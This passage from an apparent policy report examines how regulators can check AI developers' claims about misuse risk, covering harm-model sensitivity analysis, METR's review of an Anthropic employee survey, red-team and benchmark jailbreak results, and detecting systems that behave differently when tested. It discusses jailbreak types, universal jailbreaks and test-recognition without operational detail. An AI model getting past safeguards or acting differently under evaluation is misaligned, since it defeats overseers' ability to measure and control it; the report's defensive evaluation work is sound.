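Even a ten-year record is unrealistic, since developers replace their models within months. Three years without a catastrophe have a 97 per cent chance if the claim is true and a 74 per cent chance if it is false, so a clean record is weak evidence for it. A catastrophe in the first year would be strong evidence against the claim, but the regulator is supposed to act before one happens. Pooling the records of ten developers would give 100 developer-years in a decade, but the total would show only that their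 claims were too low overall, not which developers' claims were too low. The regulator therefore needs evidence that arrives sooner.

### Varying the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. In the invented example from the discussion of harm models, the limit was 10 deaths a year. The developer met it with an estimate of about 8, by assuming two attempts a year and attackers who persist for six weeks on average. A regulator with the full calculation can work out how much each input, on its own, would have to change to raise the estimate to the limit.

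| Input | Value filed | Value at which uplift reaches 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' mean persistence | 6 weeks | 6.5 weeks | +9% |
| k with AI (lower means faster success) | 30 weeks | 26 weeks | −12% |
| Delay caused by safeguards | 5 weeks | 4.4 weeks | −13% |
| Attempts per year | 2 | 2.4 | +20% |
| Deaths per successful attempt | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| k without AI | 190 weeks | 261 weeks | +38% |

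The regulator should start with persistence. The developer complies if frustrated novices give up after six weeks on average, but fails if they give up about four days later, and nobody can estimate the persistence of would-be terrorists that precisely. Small errors in the inputs could also compound. If each of the six is 10 per cent worse than filed, the estimate doubles to about 17.

To detect an optimistic harm model, a regulator needs a working copy of the calculation, not just its result. Righetti published his model of biological attacks as a web calculator so readers can enter their own assumptions and see how the result changes. Murray and colleagues similarly say that they publish specific numbers about cyberattacks, despite their uncertainty, so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

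Sensitivity analysis can show that a result is fragile without showing that it is too low, so six weeks may still be right. A developer that runs the analysis itself can also make the result look sturdy by choosing narrow ranges or changing one input at a time. It would be safer for the regulator to run the analysis and set the ranges, perhaps from an outside panel's answers.

Written safety cases are fragile in the same way. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but a reader had to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each to be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion. At 90 per cent each, confidence in the conclusion drops to 48 per cent. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument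 fails if any one of them does. Barrett and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence. They suggest ranking doubts by how much each would reduce confidence in the conclusion, how likely it is to be justified and how much work it would take to resolve. A regulator with a small staff could use the same ranking to decide what to question first.

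### Getting a second estimate

A regulator can ask other experts to estimate the decisive inputs, ideally before they see the developer's figures. Righetti's 11 reviewers did something similar when they gave their own values for the six parameters of his model, though they were reviewing his report, so his numbers may have influenced theirs. Their median for expected deaths with AI coaching was 8,000 a year, compared with his 14,000, and their 90 per cent range ran from 550 to 250,000. If a developer had used the same model and filed an estimate of 1,000 deaths a year, that would be an eighth of the reviewers' median, which would justify questions, but it would also be well within their range.

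Outside experts may dispute a harm model's premises as well as its numbers. One common premise is that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments relying on this premise may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses. But one success doesn't show how many people tried and failed, and the Active Site trial is some evidence for the premise, at least for models from mid-2025, because novices with language models did no better in the laboratory than novices without them. A harm model that assumes the answer either way leaves out this unresolved dispute.

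The value of a second estimate by outsiders depends on their access to the developer's system. If they have seen only a public summary, the developer can fairly object that they don't know the system. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, asks developers for versions without safety filters and states in its public reports when it had too little access. It also controls its analysis and does not let developers redact unfavourable findings.

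### METR and the missing answer

METR's May 2026 review shows what an outsider with access can find, although it concerns a different risk from misuse. METR examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI automating research and development, especially AI research. Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the relevant automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so the rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

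METR obtained the survey questions and a summary of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers. Five of the 16 respondents had at first given a less reassuring answer, as Anthropic had disclosed in an earlier document. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, one of the five never directly answered the question after being contacted. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and Anthropic's report in effect counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR rated this a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have said that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not directly answer.

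The answer options were arguably a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have given the same result whether every employee put the chance at 40 per cent or at 0.1 per cent. METR recommends adding an option for chances below 1 per cent or letting people write any percentage.

Following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies any pressure. Some people will misread any question, and here only employees who gave worrying answers received a message, so misreadings that led to reassuring answers went uncorrected. The corrections could therefore only make the model look less capable. METR was instead concerned that people may feel pressed to give low-risk answers in a conversation. It treated this as a minor issue and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had only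 summaries to go by.

METR also objected that the survey began by telling employees it was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and that a label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trials with software developers made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It also thought AI could speed up research dangerously while humans still chose the direction of the research, so ruling out full automation was not enough.

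METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a relevant field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. As far as METR describes it, Anthropic responded by preparing corrections. METR expected a revised report to disclose the missing answer and to describe the assumed improvements as "modest", as the survey had done. It published a second version of its review that took these changes into account. Nothing in either version suggests that Anthropic miscounted on purpose.

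Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. METR wants developers in future to have only the right to redact. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI and found the redactions in the public version justified on balance. That pilot had a more basic weakness, because the reviewers had to accept many of the company's statements in good faith. They acknowledged that their methods would not withstand a developer that set out to game the review.

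### The Mythos 5.1 decision

In September 2026 a group of outside researchers reviewed an Anthropic judgement about misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model released in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions and is open only to vetted organisations. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers, who worked only from what Anthropic had published, agreed that the model probably didn't cross this threshold, but found several weaknesses in how the company had reached its decision.

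The decision depended mostly on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Small panels can miss a minority view. If a quarter of all qualified experts would have found the model dangerous, there is a 42 per cent chance that three experts picked at random would include none of them. With ten experts, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

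The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, had understated what the model could do. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the test. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. A million tokens cost about $50, and the reviewers put a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour, so on those prices alone the ratio would be between six and 15. Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a machine, though, and the model's scores at several budgets, which the reviewers requested, would be more informative. If the model's score was still rising at a million tokens, the test understated its ability.

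Their strongest criticism was that Anthropic had apparently not asked any outsider to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities or verify the company's conclusion, although it had given outsiders an early version to test for other risks. Britain's AI Security Institute did not test the model before release either, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Mowshowitz notes on his blog thezvi that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the company's August Risk Report but had not.

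The September reviewers could criticise the number of experts and the token budget because Anthropic had published enough about both. But they had no way to find a problem like the missing survey answer, which METR learned about only from private correspondence.

### A common reference case

A developer's harm estimate may be lower than everyone else's because its product is safer. A regulator can rule out this explanation by giving every developer the same fictional product to assess, as bank supervisors do with test portfolios. In 2013 the Basel Committee published an exercise in which 32 large international banks estimated the risk of lending to the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent, such differences could move the ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction,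 though the effect was smaller for most banks. Similar disagreement among developers would matter under a limit on expected harm, because compliance depends on the estimated level of risk.

For AI misuse, the regulator could describe an imaginary assistant and fix everything that depends on the product, such as its scores on dangerous tasks, the number of users and the delay its safeguards cause. Each developer would then estimate how many people attempt an attack, how long they persist, how much damage they do and how often they succeed without AI. Any differences between the developers' harm estimates would come from their assumptions about attackers. Righetti's six parameters would be a reasonable template for biological risks.

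Comparisons between developers provide only weak evidence when there are few of them. If five developers rank in random order, the one with the most to gain from a low estimate will give the lowest figure a fifth of the time. The chance of it doing so three times in a row is less than 1 per cent if the order is random in each round, but a sincerely optimistic team will be optimistic every year. Comparing a developer's own assumptions across cases is therefore more useful. If a company assumes that attackers persist for ten weeks in the reference case but six weeks in the filing for its own product, it has to explain why attackers would give up sooner on its product.

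A developer that expects this comparison can use the same optimistic assumptions in both places. The regulator could make that harder by collecting the reference estimates well before a launch, when the developer doesn't yet know which inputs will decide whether it complies. But no comparison will reveal an error that all the developers share, for instance because they all hired the same consultants.

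### Forecasts that come due sooner

A harm model also includes forecasts of events that are common enough to check within months. Suppose a developer forecasts that it will ban 12 accounts a year for serious attempts to get help with weapons, but the actual rate is 120. The forecast implies an average of one ban a month, and the actual average is ten. These are the same averages as in the example of catastrophes over 100 years, so rejecting the forecast if there are five or more bans in a month has the same small chance of a false alarm and the same 97 per cent chance of catching the error, but takes a month instead of a century.

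The developer has to put each forecast in writing before the data come in, and include a number, a date and a method of counting. Anthropic's forecast of how often public jailbreaks would be available came fairly close to this. Regular publication also helps, because it lets a regulator compare old forecasts with events. In a proposal for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, which would allow this comparison twice a year.

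The number of bans and detected attempts depends on how hard the developer looks. WDBO reported on an Anthropic review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, which included attempts to use the company's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. A count of such attempts is a minimum because it leaves out those Anthropic failed to notice. A developer that forecasts 12 bans can also meet its forecast by searching less thoroughly. The regulator would therefore need to know how much traffic the developer examined and how many planted test requests it caught.

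A regulator can check the assumed delay against the price of a jailbreak, which doesn't depend on the developer's own monitoring. In the invented example, the filed estimate of 8 deaths a year assumes that safeguards delay an attacker for five weeks. If a working jailbreak is on sale for what most attackers could earn in a day, a buyer's delay is closer to one day, and the estimate rises to about 26 with every other assumption unchanged. This holds even if the seller spent months finding the jailbreak, since he can sell it many times. But illegal markets are full of fakes, so the regulator would need someone to buy the jailbreak and test it.

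Persistence, which mattered most in the sensitivity analysis, may be partly observable too. A developer's records can show how long blocked or banned users keep coming back. A developer could fairly object that most of these users are curious hobbyists, who may behave differently from someone planning an attack. Intermediate forecasts in general have this problem, because a developer who forecasts common misuse accurately may still be wrong about the rare attackers who account for most of the harm.

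### Internal documents and whistleblowers

None of the methods so far shows what the developer itself believed. To find out, the regulator needs the documents behind the filing, such as earlier versions of the harm model, the experts' original answers and messages about why a number changed. It should also look at estimates the developer made for other purposes. If the filing assumed 12 serious cases a year but the abuse team hired enough people to handle 120, somebody in the company expected more misuse than the company reported. The interest rates in the bank studies revealed a similar mismatch.

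Earlier drafts with higher estimates are weak evidence of gaming by themselves, because a careful team also revises its numbers. The evidence is much stronger if the revisions stopped as soon as the estimate fell below the limit, or if the team double-checked only the inputs that made the estimate too high. A developer can respond to such inspections by writing less down or by settling sensitive questions in meetings. The regulator would then need to require developers to keep every run of the harm model, including simulated panels.

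A company that discloses information voluntarily may not share everything an investigator wants. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives questioned Anthropic after the company's models carried out real attacks during cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter, the office complained that Anthropic had described further experiments without sharing the results. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but an investigator without the legal power to demand documents can't find out whether it did.

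Employees can tell a regulator which documents to ask for and describe decisions that nobody recorded. A useful disclosure would name the input, the higher value the team considered and the people who rejected it. General warnings help less because they don't give the regulator a particular number to check. One example is the Anthropic researcher, mentioned in WDBO, who announced his resignation over concerns that AI companies, including his own, were not acting responsibly.

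Whistleblowers need protection from dismissal and permission to share confidential material with the regulator. Even then, whistleblowing works only if somebody knows that the estimate is too low. If a team has convinced itself of each favourable assumption, there may be no secret to reveal. A developer can also describe a disclosure as an ordinary professional disagreement, and it may well be one, so the regulator still has to compare the disclosure with the documents.

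### When an assumption is indefensible

A regulator can usually show that an assumption is optimistic if most independent experts give a less favourable number. For many individual inputs, though, it is close to impossible to show that no reasonable expert could hold the assumption, because respectable experts disagree so widely.

A regulator may find it easier to challenge a developer's assumptions as a set than one at a time. Suppose each of six inputs is as favourable to the developer as the most optimistic quarter of experts would make it. The developer can defend each one by pointing to the experts who agree. But if experts' views on the six inputs were independent, only one expert in 4,096 would be that optimistic about all of them. Someone who is optimistic about one input is probably optimistic about others, so the real share will be larger, and the regulator shouldn't estimate it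 by multiplying the fractions. It should ask each expert for a complete set of inputs, calculate the harm each set implies, and count how many of the estimates are as low as the developer's. The method used by Murray and colleagues could easily provide these estimates, since they run the calculation separately for each expert before combining the results.

Even if none of 20 randomly chosen experts arrives at a total as low as the developer's, up to 14 per cent of all experts could still do so, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The developer needs to find only one such expert to testify that its estimate is reasonable.

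A regulator that had to prove an estimate unreasonable before objecting would therefore seldom object. METR's review avoids this problem by rating how well the evidence supports a claim separately from whether METR agrees with the claim. METR could then find Anthropic's evidence inadequate while accepting that the risk was very low. Similarly, a regulator could tell the developer in the worked example that the filing gives no good reason to expect attackers to quit after six weeks, without proving that they persist for ten.

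## How a regulator can detect overfitted safeguards

A regulator can check a robustness score by attacking the system, without waiting for anyone to cause harm. The basic method is to compare the success rates of known and held-out attacks. A large gap suggests that the safeguards are overfitted.

Suppose a developer claims that 1 per cent of attempts succeed, when the true rate for new attacks is 10 per cent. The regulator's testers make 100 independent attempts with fresh attacks and reject the claim if five or more succeed. With this rule, they would reject a true claim about 0.3 per cent of the time and this false one about 98 per cent of the time. The expected numbers of successes, one and ten, match those in the example of catastrophes over a century, but testers could finish 100 attempts in a day.

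The rule works this well only because the claim is wrong by a factor of ten. It rarely catches smaller exaggerations.

| True success rate | Chance of catching a claim of 1% with 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 3% | 18% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 98% |

The testers would need about 3,200 attempts to distinguish 2 per cent from 1 per cent as reliably as the rule distinguishes 10 per cent from 1 per cent.

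Safeguards may also stop fewer new attacks than known ones because the new attacks are better. The regulator can rule this out by commissioning all the attacks at the same time and randomly choosing half to show the developer. The two halves are then about equally hard to stop, with any difference due to chance. Suppose the regulator commissions 400 attacks and shows the developer 200. A few months later, two of those 200 succeed, as do 20 of the 200 held back. If the developer's work had protected equally well against both halves, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one test in 10,000. The result would show that the safeguards are overfitted, but not that anyone intended this, since a responsible developer patches the attacks it knows about.

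### What fresh attacks can miss

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they seldom are. Testers usually apply a few jailbreak methods to many harmful requests, and a method that works on one request will probably work on others. In the extreme case, each method works on every request or on none. Suppose the 100 attempts consist of five methods applied to 20 requests each, and one method in ten gets past the safeguards. The chance that none of the five works is 59 per cent, so the regulator would catch the false claim only 41 per cent of the time. It would also reject a true claim about 5 per cent of the time, because a single working method produces 20 successes. A hundred methods with one request each would be a far better test, but testers would have to devise that many methods.

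Writing good attacks also takes skill. A held-out set written by amateurs might fail against almost any safeguards, so overfitted safeguards could still score well. The regulator can check for this by first trying the attacks on a system with known weaknesses. If they fail there too, a good result against the developer's system is only weak evidence that its safeguards work.

A pass also does not rule out a better attack. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 1 per cent, but only for attacks like the ones it tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* gave several examples of defences that stopped nearly all attacks until somebody adapted one to them. The number of attackers also matters. If a universal jailbreak takes an average of 200 hours of skilled work to find, and every hour is equally likely to produce it, a red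 team that puts in 40 hours of work has an 18 per cent chance of finding it. If a hundred equally skilled people each spend 40 hours on the released product, at least one of them will almost certainly find it.

### An undisclosed set of attacks

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tried to build a robustness test that developers cannot train on. MLCommons is a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The researchers tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. They sent each request plainly and then disguised it with jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent of the total to 18.65 per cent. (They used 12 jailbreaks but left one out of the results because their automated judge could not assess it properly.)

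MLCommons keeps the specific attacks and the disguised prompts secret, partly to stop developers from fitting their models to them. However, all the methods come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and the 264 requests come from a set that MLCommons publishes for practice. A developer could have trained on both without seeing any of the secret prompts. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a method nobody has published yet.

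The increase of 7.57 percentage points is also an average of very different results. The increase was about 21 points among the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, which implies that the five larger models, taken together, gave about as many unsafe answers without the attacks as with them. Role-play and template attacks obtained unsafe answers 35.7 per cent of the time, but encoding tricks and several other types succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time. A real attacker would soon drop the methods that don't work, so the success rate of the best attacks is more informative for a regulator than the average.

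The attacks had the largest effects on the subjects where models most reliably refused plain requests. Unsafe answers rose from 3.65 to 17.85 per cent for indiscriminate weapons, and from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent for violent crime. Maple and colleagues point out that an attack has the most refusals to bypass on these subjects. However, the starting figures rest on very little data. Eight models each received 24 requests per subject, so 1.56 per cent is three answers out of 192.

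Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues consider several explanations but cannot tell which is right. The models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or they may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused regardless of the content. The judge may also have failed to understand disguised answers. Robustness alone doesn't quite explain the result, because a model that understands every disguised request should give unsafe answers equally often with and without the disguise. But if the differences are small, they could be due to chance.

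The judge's errors complicate detection. When Maple and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers, it passed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe answers as unsafe. They accept that this makes the absolute rates imprecise. They consider the judge stable enough to rank models against each other, but warn that its errors may vary between models and attacks.

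The published error rates cannot apply to all the benchmark's answers. A judge that flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers would produce an unsafe rate of at least 37.9 per cent even for a model that never gave a harmful answer, yet the measured rates are 11 and 19 per cent. The 859 answers used for the comparison with humans were presumably harder to judge than most. They came from only 15 requests, and one person labelled nearly all of them, although nine people labelled the first 40 and agreed well on which were unsafe. A regulator that used these error rates to correct the benchmark's results would get a negative number of unsafe answers, so it would need error rates measured on a random sample of answers from its own test.

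### A control with harmless requests

The explanations for the three odd results predict different outcomes for harmless requests. A regulator could disguise a harmless question, such as how to repair a bicycle tyre, with the same jailbreaks and compare the answers with those to the plain question.

| Explanation | Harmless request, plain | Harmless request, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| The model is robust | Useful answer | Useful answer |
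| The model doesn't understand the disguise | Useful answer | Confused or irrelevant answer |
| The model refuses the form of the attack | Useful answer | Refusal |
| The judge can't read disguised answers | Useful answer | Useful answer, but the judge misreads it |

The first and last rows differ only in how the judge assesses the answer, so a person has to read a sample of the answers. The harmless questions should also resemble the harmful ones in length, difficulty and subject. If the harmless questions were all about bicycles, a model might answer them because bicycles are obviously safe, and the regulator would miss a tendency to refuse disguised questions about chemistry.

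*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* used a control of this kind for encoded prompts. MLCommons has not yet added one, but Maple and colleagues say that future work may test refusals caused by the form of a jailbreak separately from refusals caused by the harmful request inside it. They also reasonably note that refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak may inconvenience ordinary users little, since few of them phrase harmless questions that way. But if the control shows that a model refuses prompts because of their form, the regulator should give more weight to attacks in forms that nobody has published.

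A model that is too weak to understand a coded request prevents misuse only temporarily. The developer may later replace it with a model that can understand the request, and robustness would then fall even though the safeguards had not changed.

### Expert attackers

A skilled red team can adapt its attacks to the defence it faces, which a fixed set of attacks can't do, however new they are. The longest public record of such red teaming comes from Britain. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its red team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden requests about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

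Testers eventually broke every system's safeguards, but some took much more effort than others. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on leading systems released six months apart, an expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both systems would have failed a pass-or-fail test, even though the second took roughly 40 times as much effort to break.

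The fortyfold figure compares just two systems on one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it shouldn't be read as general progress. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, puts the time needed to jailbreak a system at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. This gap could arise because a developer fitted its safeguards to a test about biology, or because it sensibly put its effort into the most dangerous subject first. The institute adds that misuse is easier to block where a subject has few legitimate uses. The figures can't separate these explanations, but they do show that a score on one subject shouldn't be used to approve safeguards on another.

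More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack either. In data from a public competition, the institute found almost no correlation between models' scores on a difficult science test and their resistance to attack. It concludes that robustness depends mainly on how much work developers put into their defences.

These times also measure only the effort an expert needs to make a model comply. A novice would probably take much longer, and the institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Before using these times in a harm model, a regulator would therefore have to convert them into an estimate of how long real attackers would be delayed.

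Results from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks. The institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was better. The security firm Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, and the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

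In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which gives a different impression of GPT-5.6. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs varied by a factor of more than a hundred. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

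The two sets of results on GPT-5.6 may both be right, because OpenAI had patched the reported jailbreaks before release, and different testers look for different weaknesses with different budgets. But a regulator that had seen only FAR.AI's result could easily have concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. "None found below $14,000" is more useful than "secure" because the regulator can see how hard the testers looked.

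Human experts may also become less of a bottleneck. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools could let a regulator produce many new attacks, but using one method repeatedly would bring back the problem of attempts that succeed or fail together.

### Too little time and access

Red-team results depend on how much time the testers have. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers report that in 2026 they sometimes had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Many also had to share a single connection with a request cap, which they reached before they could run a large test.

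A short testing window can hide weaknesses in safeguards. In Anthropic's public challenge, the four people who found answers to all eight questions took at least 33 hours each. A tester with three eight-hour days would have run out of time and accurately reported finding no universal jailbreak. Unless the report gave the hours spent, readers could not have distinguished those safeguards from ones that withstand a thousand hours of attack. A cap on requests can also hide problems, because testers who can make only 100 attempts instead of 3,200 will miss most claims that are wrong by a factor of two.

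Fresh tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Held-out jailbreaks are probably cheaper, but they too lose their value once the developer has seen them, so the regulator has to keep paying for new ones.

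Testers usually have access only because developers choose to grant it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said "you have to stay on their good side", and he sees short testing windows and limited access as consequences of this dependence. The dependence also gives testers a reason to soften their reports. A developer worried about its safeguards can offer less testing time, and the regulator may be unable to tell this from an ordinary rush to release.

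### How Volkswagen was caught

More time doesn't help if the system behaves differently under test. The best-known example comes from the car industry. American regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured them on the road instead, for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them on five routes in California that included motorways, city traffic and hills. They also drove the Passat about 4,000 kilometres on a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle.

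On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens met the limit when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory. The BMW generally met the limit on the road, except on the hilly rural route.

Chance or a badly tuned engine could hardly explain differences this large, though three cars would be far too few to detect a difference of 10 or 20 per cent. The researchers also compared each Volkswagen's laboratory results with its own road results, so the gap couldn't be due to one car being dirtier than another. The BMW helped to rule out the excuse that no diesel could meet the limit on real roads.

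The measurements didn't reveal the cause. After the researchers published their report in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California found that the updated cars still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesels for the next model year. The Environmental Protection Agency explained that the software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to recognise a laboratory test, and turned the emission controls fully on only during one. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. The road tests had shown within months that something was wrong, but it took more than a year after the report to establish that it was deliberate.

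An AI regulator could copy the design by running the same attacks twice, once through the access the developer provides for testing and once through accounts that the regulator's staff open as ordinary customers. If 1 per cent of the attacks succeed through the first and 10 per cent through the second, either customers get weaker safeguards than testers or the system responds to some sign that it is being tested. As in the Volkswagen case, the regulator would still have to find out whether the difference was deliberate. A wrong setting could have the same effect, and a configuration problem kept the British institute from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

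This is harder with AI than with cars. A car stays as it was when the researchers bought it, but a developer can change an online model between the first test and the second, so the regulator has to run both at about the same time. The developer might recognise the regulator's accounts by their payment details or by an unusual number of attacks, so the regulator would need many accounts and realistic ordinary traffic. The developer would ban some of these accounts, which is useful to know because bans are one of the safeguards. The regulator would also need legal permission to break the developer's terms of use.

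Undercover accounts also can't detect a model that recognises a test from the wording of the prompts. If the regulator sends the same test-like prompts through both routes, the model will refuse them equally often. To catch this, testers have to vary the wording, for example by writing half the prompts in the style of real misuse that the developer has logged.

### Should the test be secret?

All these methods work better if the developer doesn't know in advance what the tests will contain. But a secret test is hard to challenge, and a firm that fails it may reasonably want to know why. US bank regulators have argued about this for years. Every year the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary recession. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, explains that the Federal Reserve has used the results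 since 2020 to set a major part of each bank's capital requirement.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and until 2025 its vice chair for supervision, has argued for keeping the Fed's stress test models secret. He compared full disclosure to handing out a test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. National Mortgage News' *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that he expects banks to arrange their balance sheets to suit the published models and scenarios.

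Suppose, for example, that the model predicts banks will lose 8 per cent on one kind of loan in a recession and 4 per cent on another, when the true figure is 6 per cent for both. A bank that knows this can move $10 billion from the first kind to the second. Its predicted loss falls from $800 million to $400 million, but its real expected loss stays at $600 million. If all the banks do the same, they also end up exposed to the same kind of loan.

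Barr also objected that public consultation makes a test slow to change. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that the stress test could become an "ossified exercise" that gives false comfort. A few months later, the Board proposed to keep banks' capital buffers at their existing levels instead of updating them with the 2026 results. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) presented this as the stagnation he had predicted.

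The case for disclosure starts with fairness. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, complained of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of any meaningful appeals process, as quoted in Volkova's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. The Bank Policy Institute considers the worry about gaming misplaced or greatly exaggerated, though its members would gain from lower requirements. In remarks published by the House Financial Services Committee, a speaker made the cleverer argument that if banks do better after disclosure without becoming safer, the fault lies in the models, not the disclosure.

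That is true in the example, where a model that predicted 6 per cent for both kinds of loan would leave nothing to exploit. But a regulator will never have a perfect model of a recession, and secrecy limits the damage that the model's errors can do. Disclosure, however, might help the regulator find those errors, since outsiders could point out that the 8 and the 4 should both be 6. Whether that benefit outweighs the gaming depends on how quickly the regulator corrects the errors, and Barr's point about stagnation suggests that it may be slow.

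The Federal Reserve has chosen disclosure for now. It set out its plan in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) and invited comments on the models. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board adopted final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The Federal Reserve (2026) says the changes will make the test more transparent and publicly accountable and capital requirements less volatile. It will ask for public comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's two most recent results.

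TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Federal Reserve expects this to roughly halve yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total. Barr dissented again and predicted that the test would be significantly weaker. Hill's *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (2026) reports that banking groups have since dropped a lawsuit against the stress tests.

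Both sides are mostly making predictions, and the coming tests should provide some evidence. If the banks' results improve over the next few years while other measures of their risk do not, Barr's warning will look justified.

The case for secrecy is stronger for jailbreak tests than for bank models, because a published list of working attacks would directly help criminals. The committee speaker's argument is also weaker here. An economist can at least aim for a correct estimate of losses, but test attacks are always a small sample of what an attacker might try, so disclosing them will always leave something to exploit. Jailbreaks also change within months, so a test that needed a year of consultation would be out of date before anyone ran it.

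Bowman's complaint about appeals does apply to secret tests. If a developer fails because the judge mistook safe answers for harmful ones, it cannot show this unless somebody can examine the answers. Secrecy can also hide the tester's own mistakes. Maple and colleagues discovered after their test that one of the eight models had helped generate some of the attacks, which may have made that model look weaker than it is. They disclosed the problem and calculated that it could not change the model's grade, but a less careful tester might never have noticed it.

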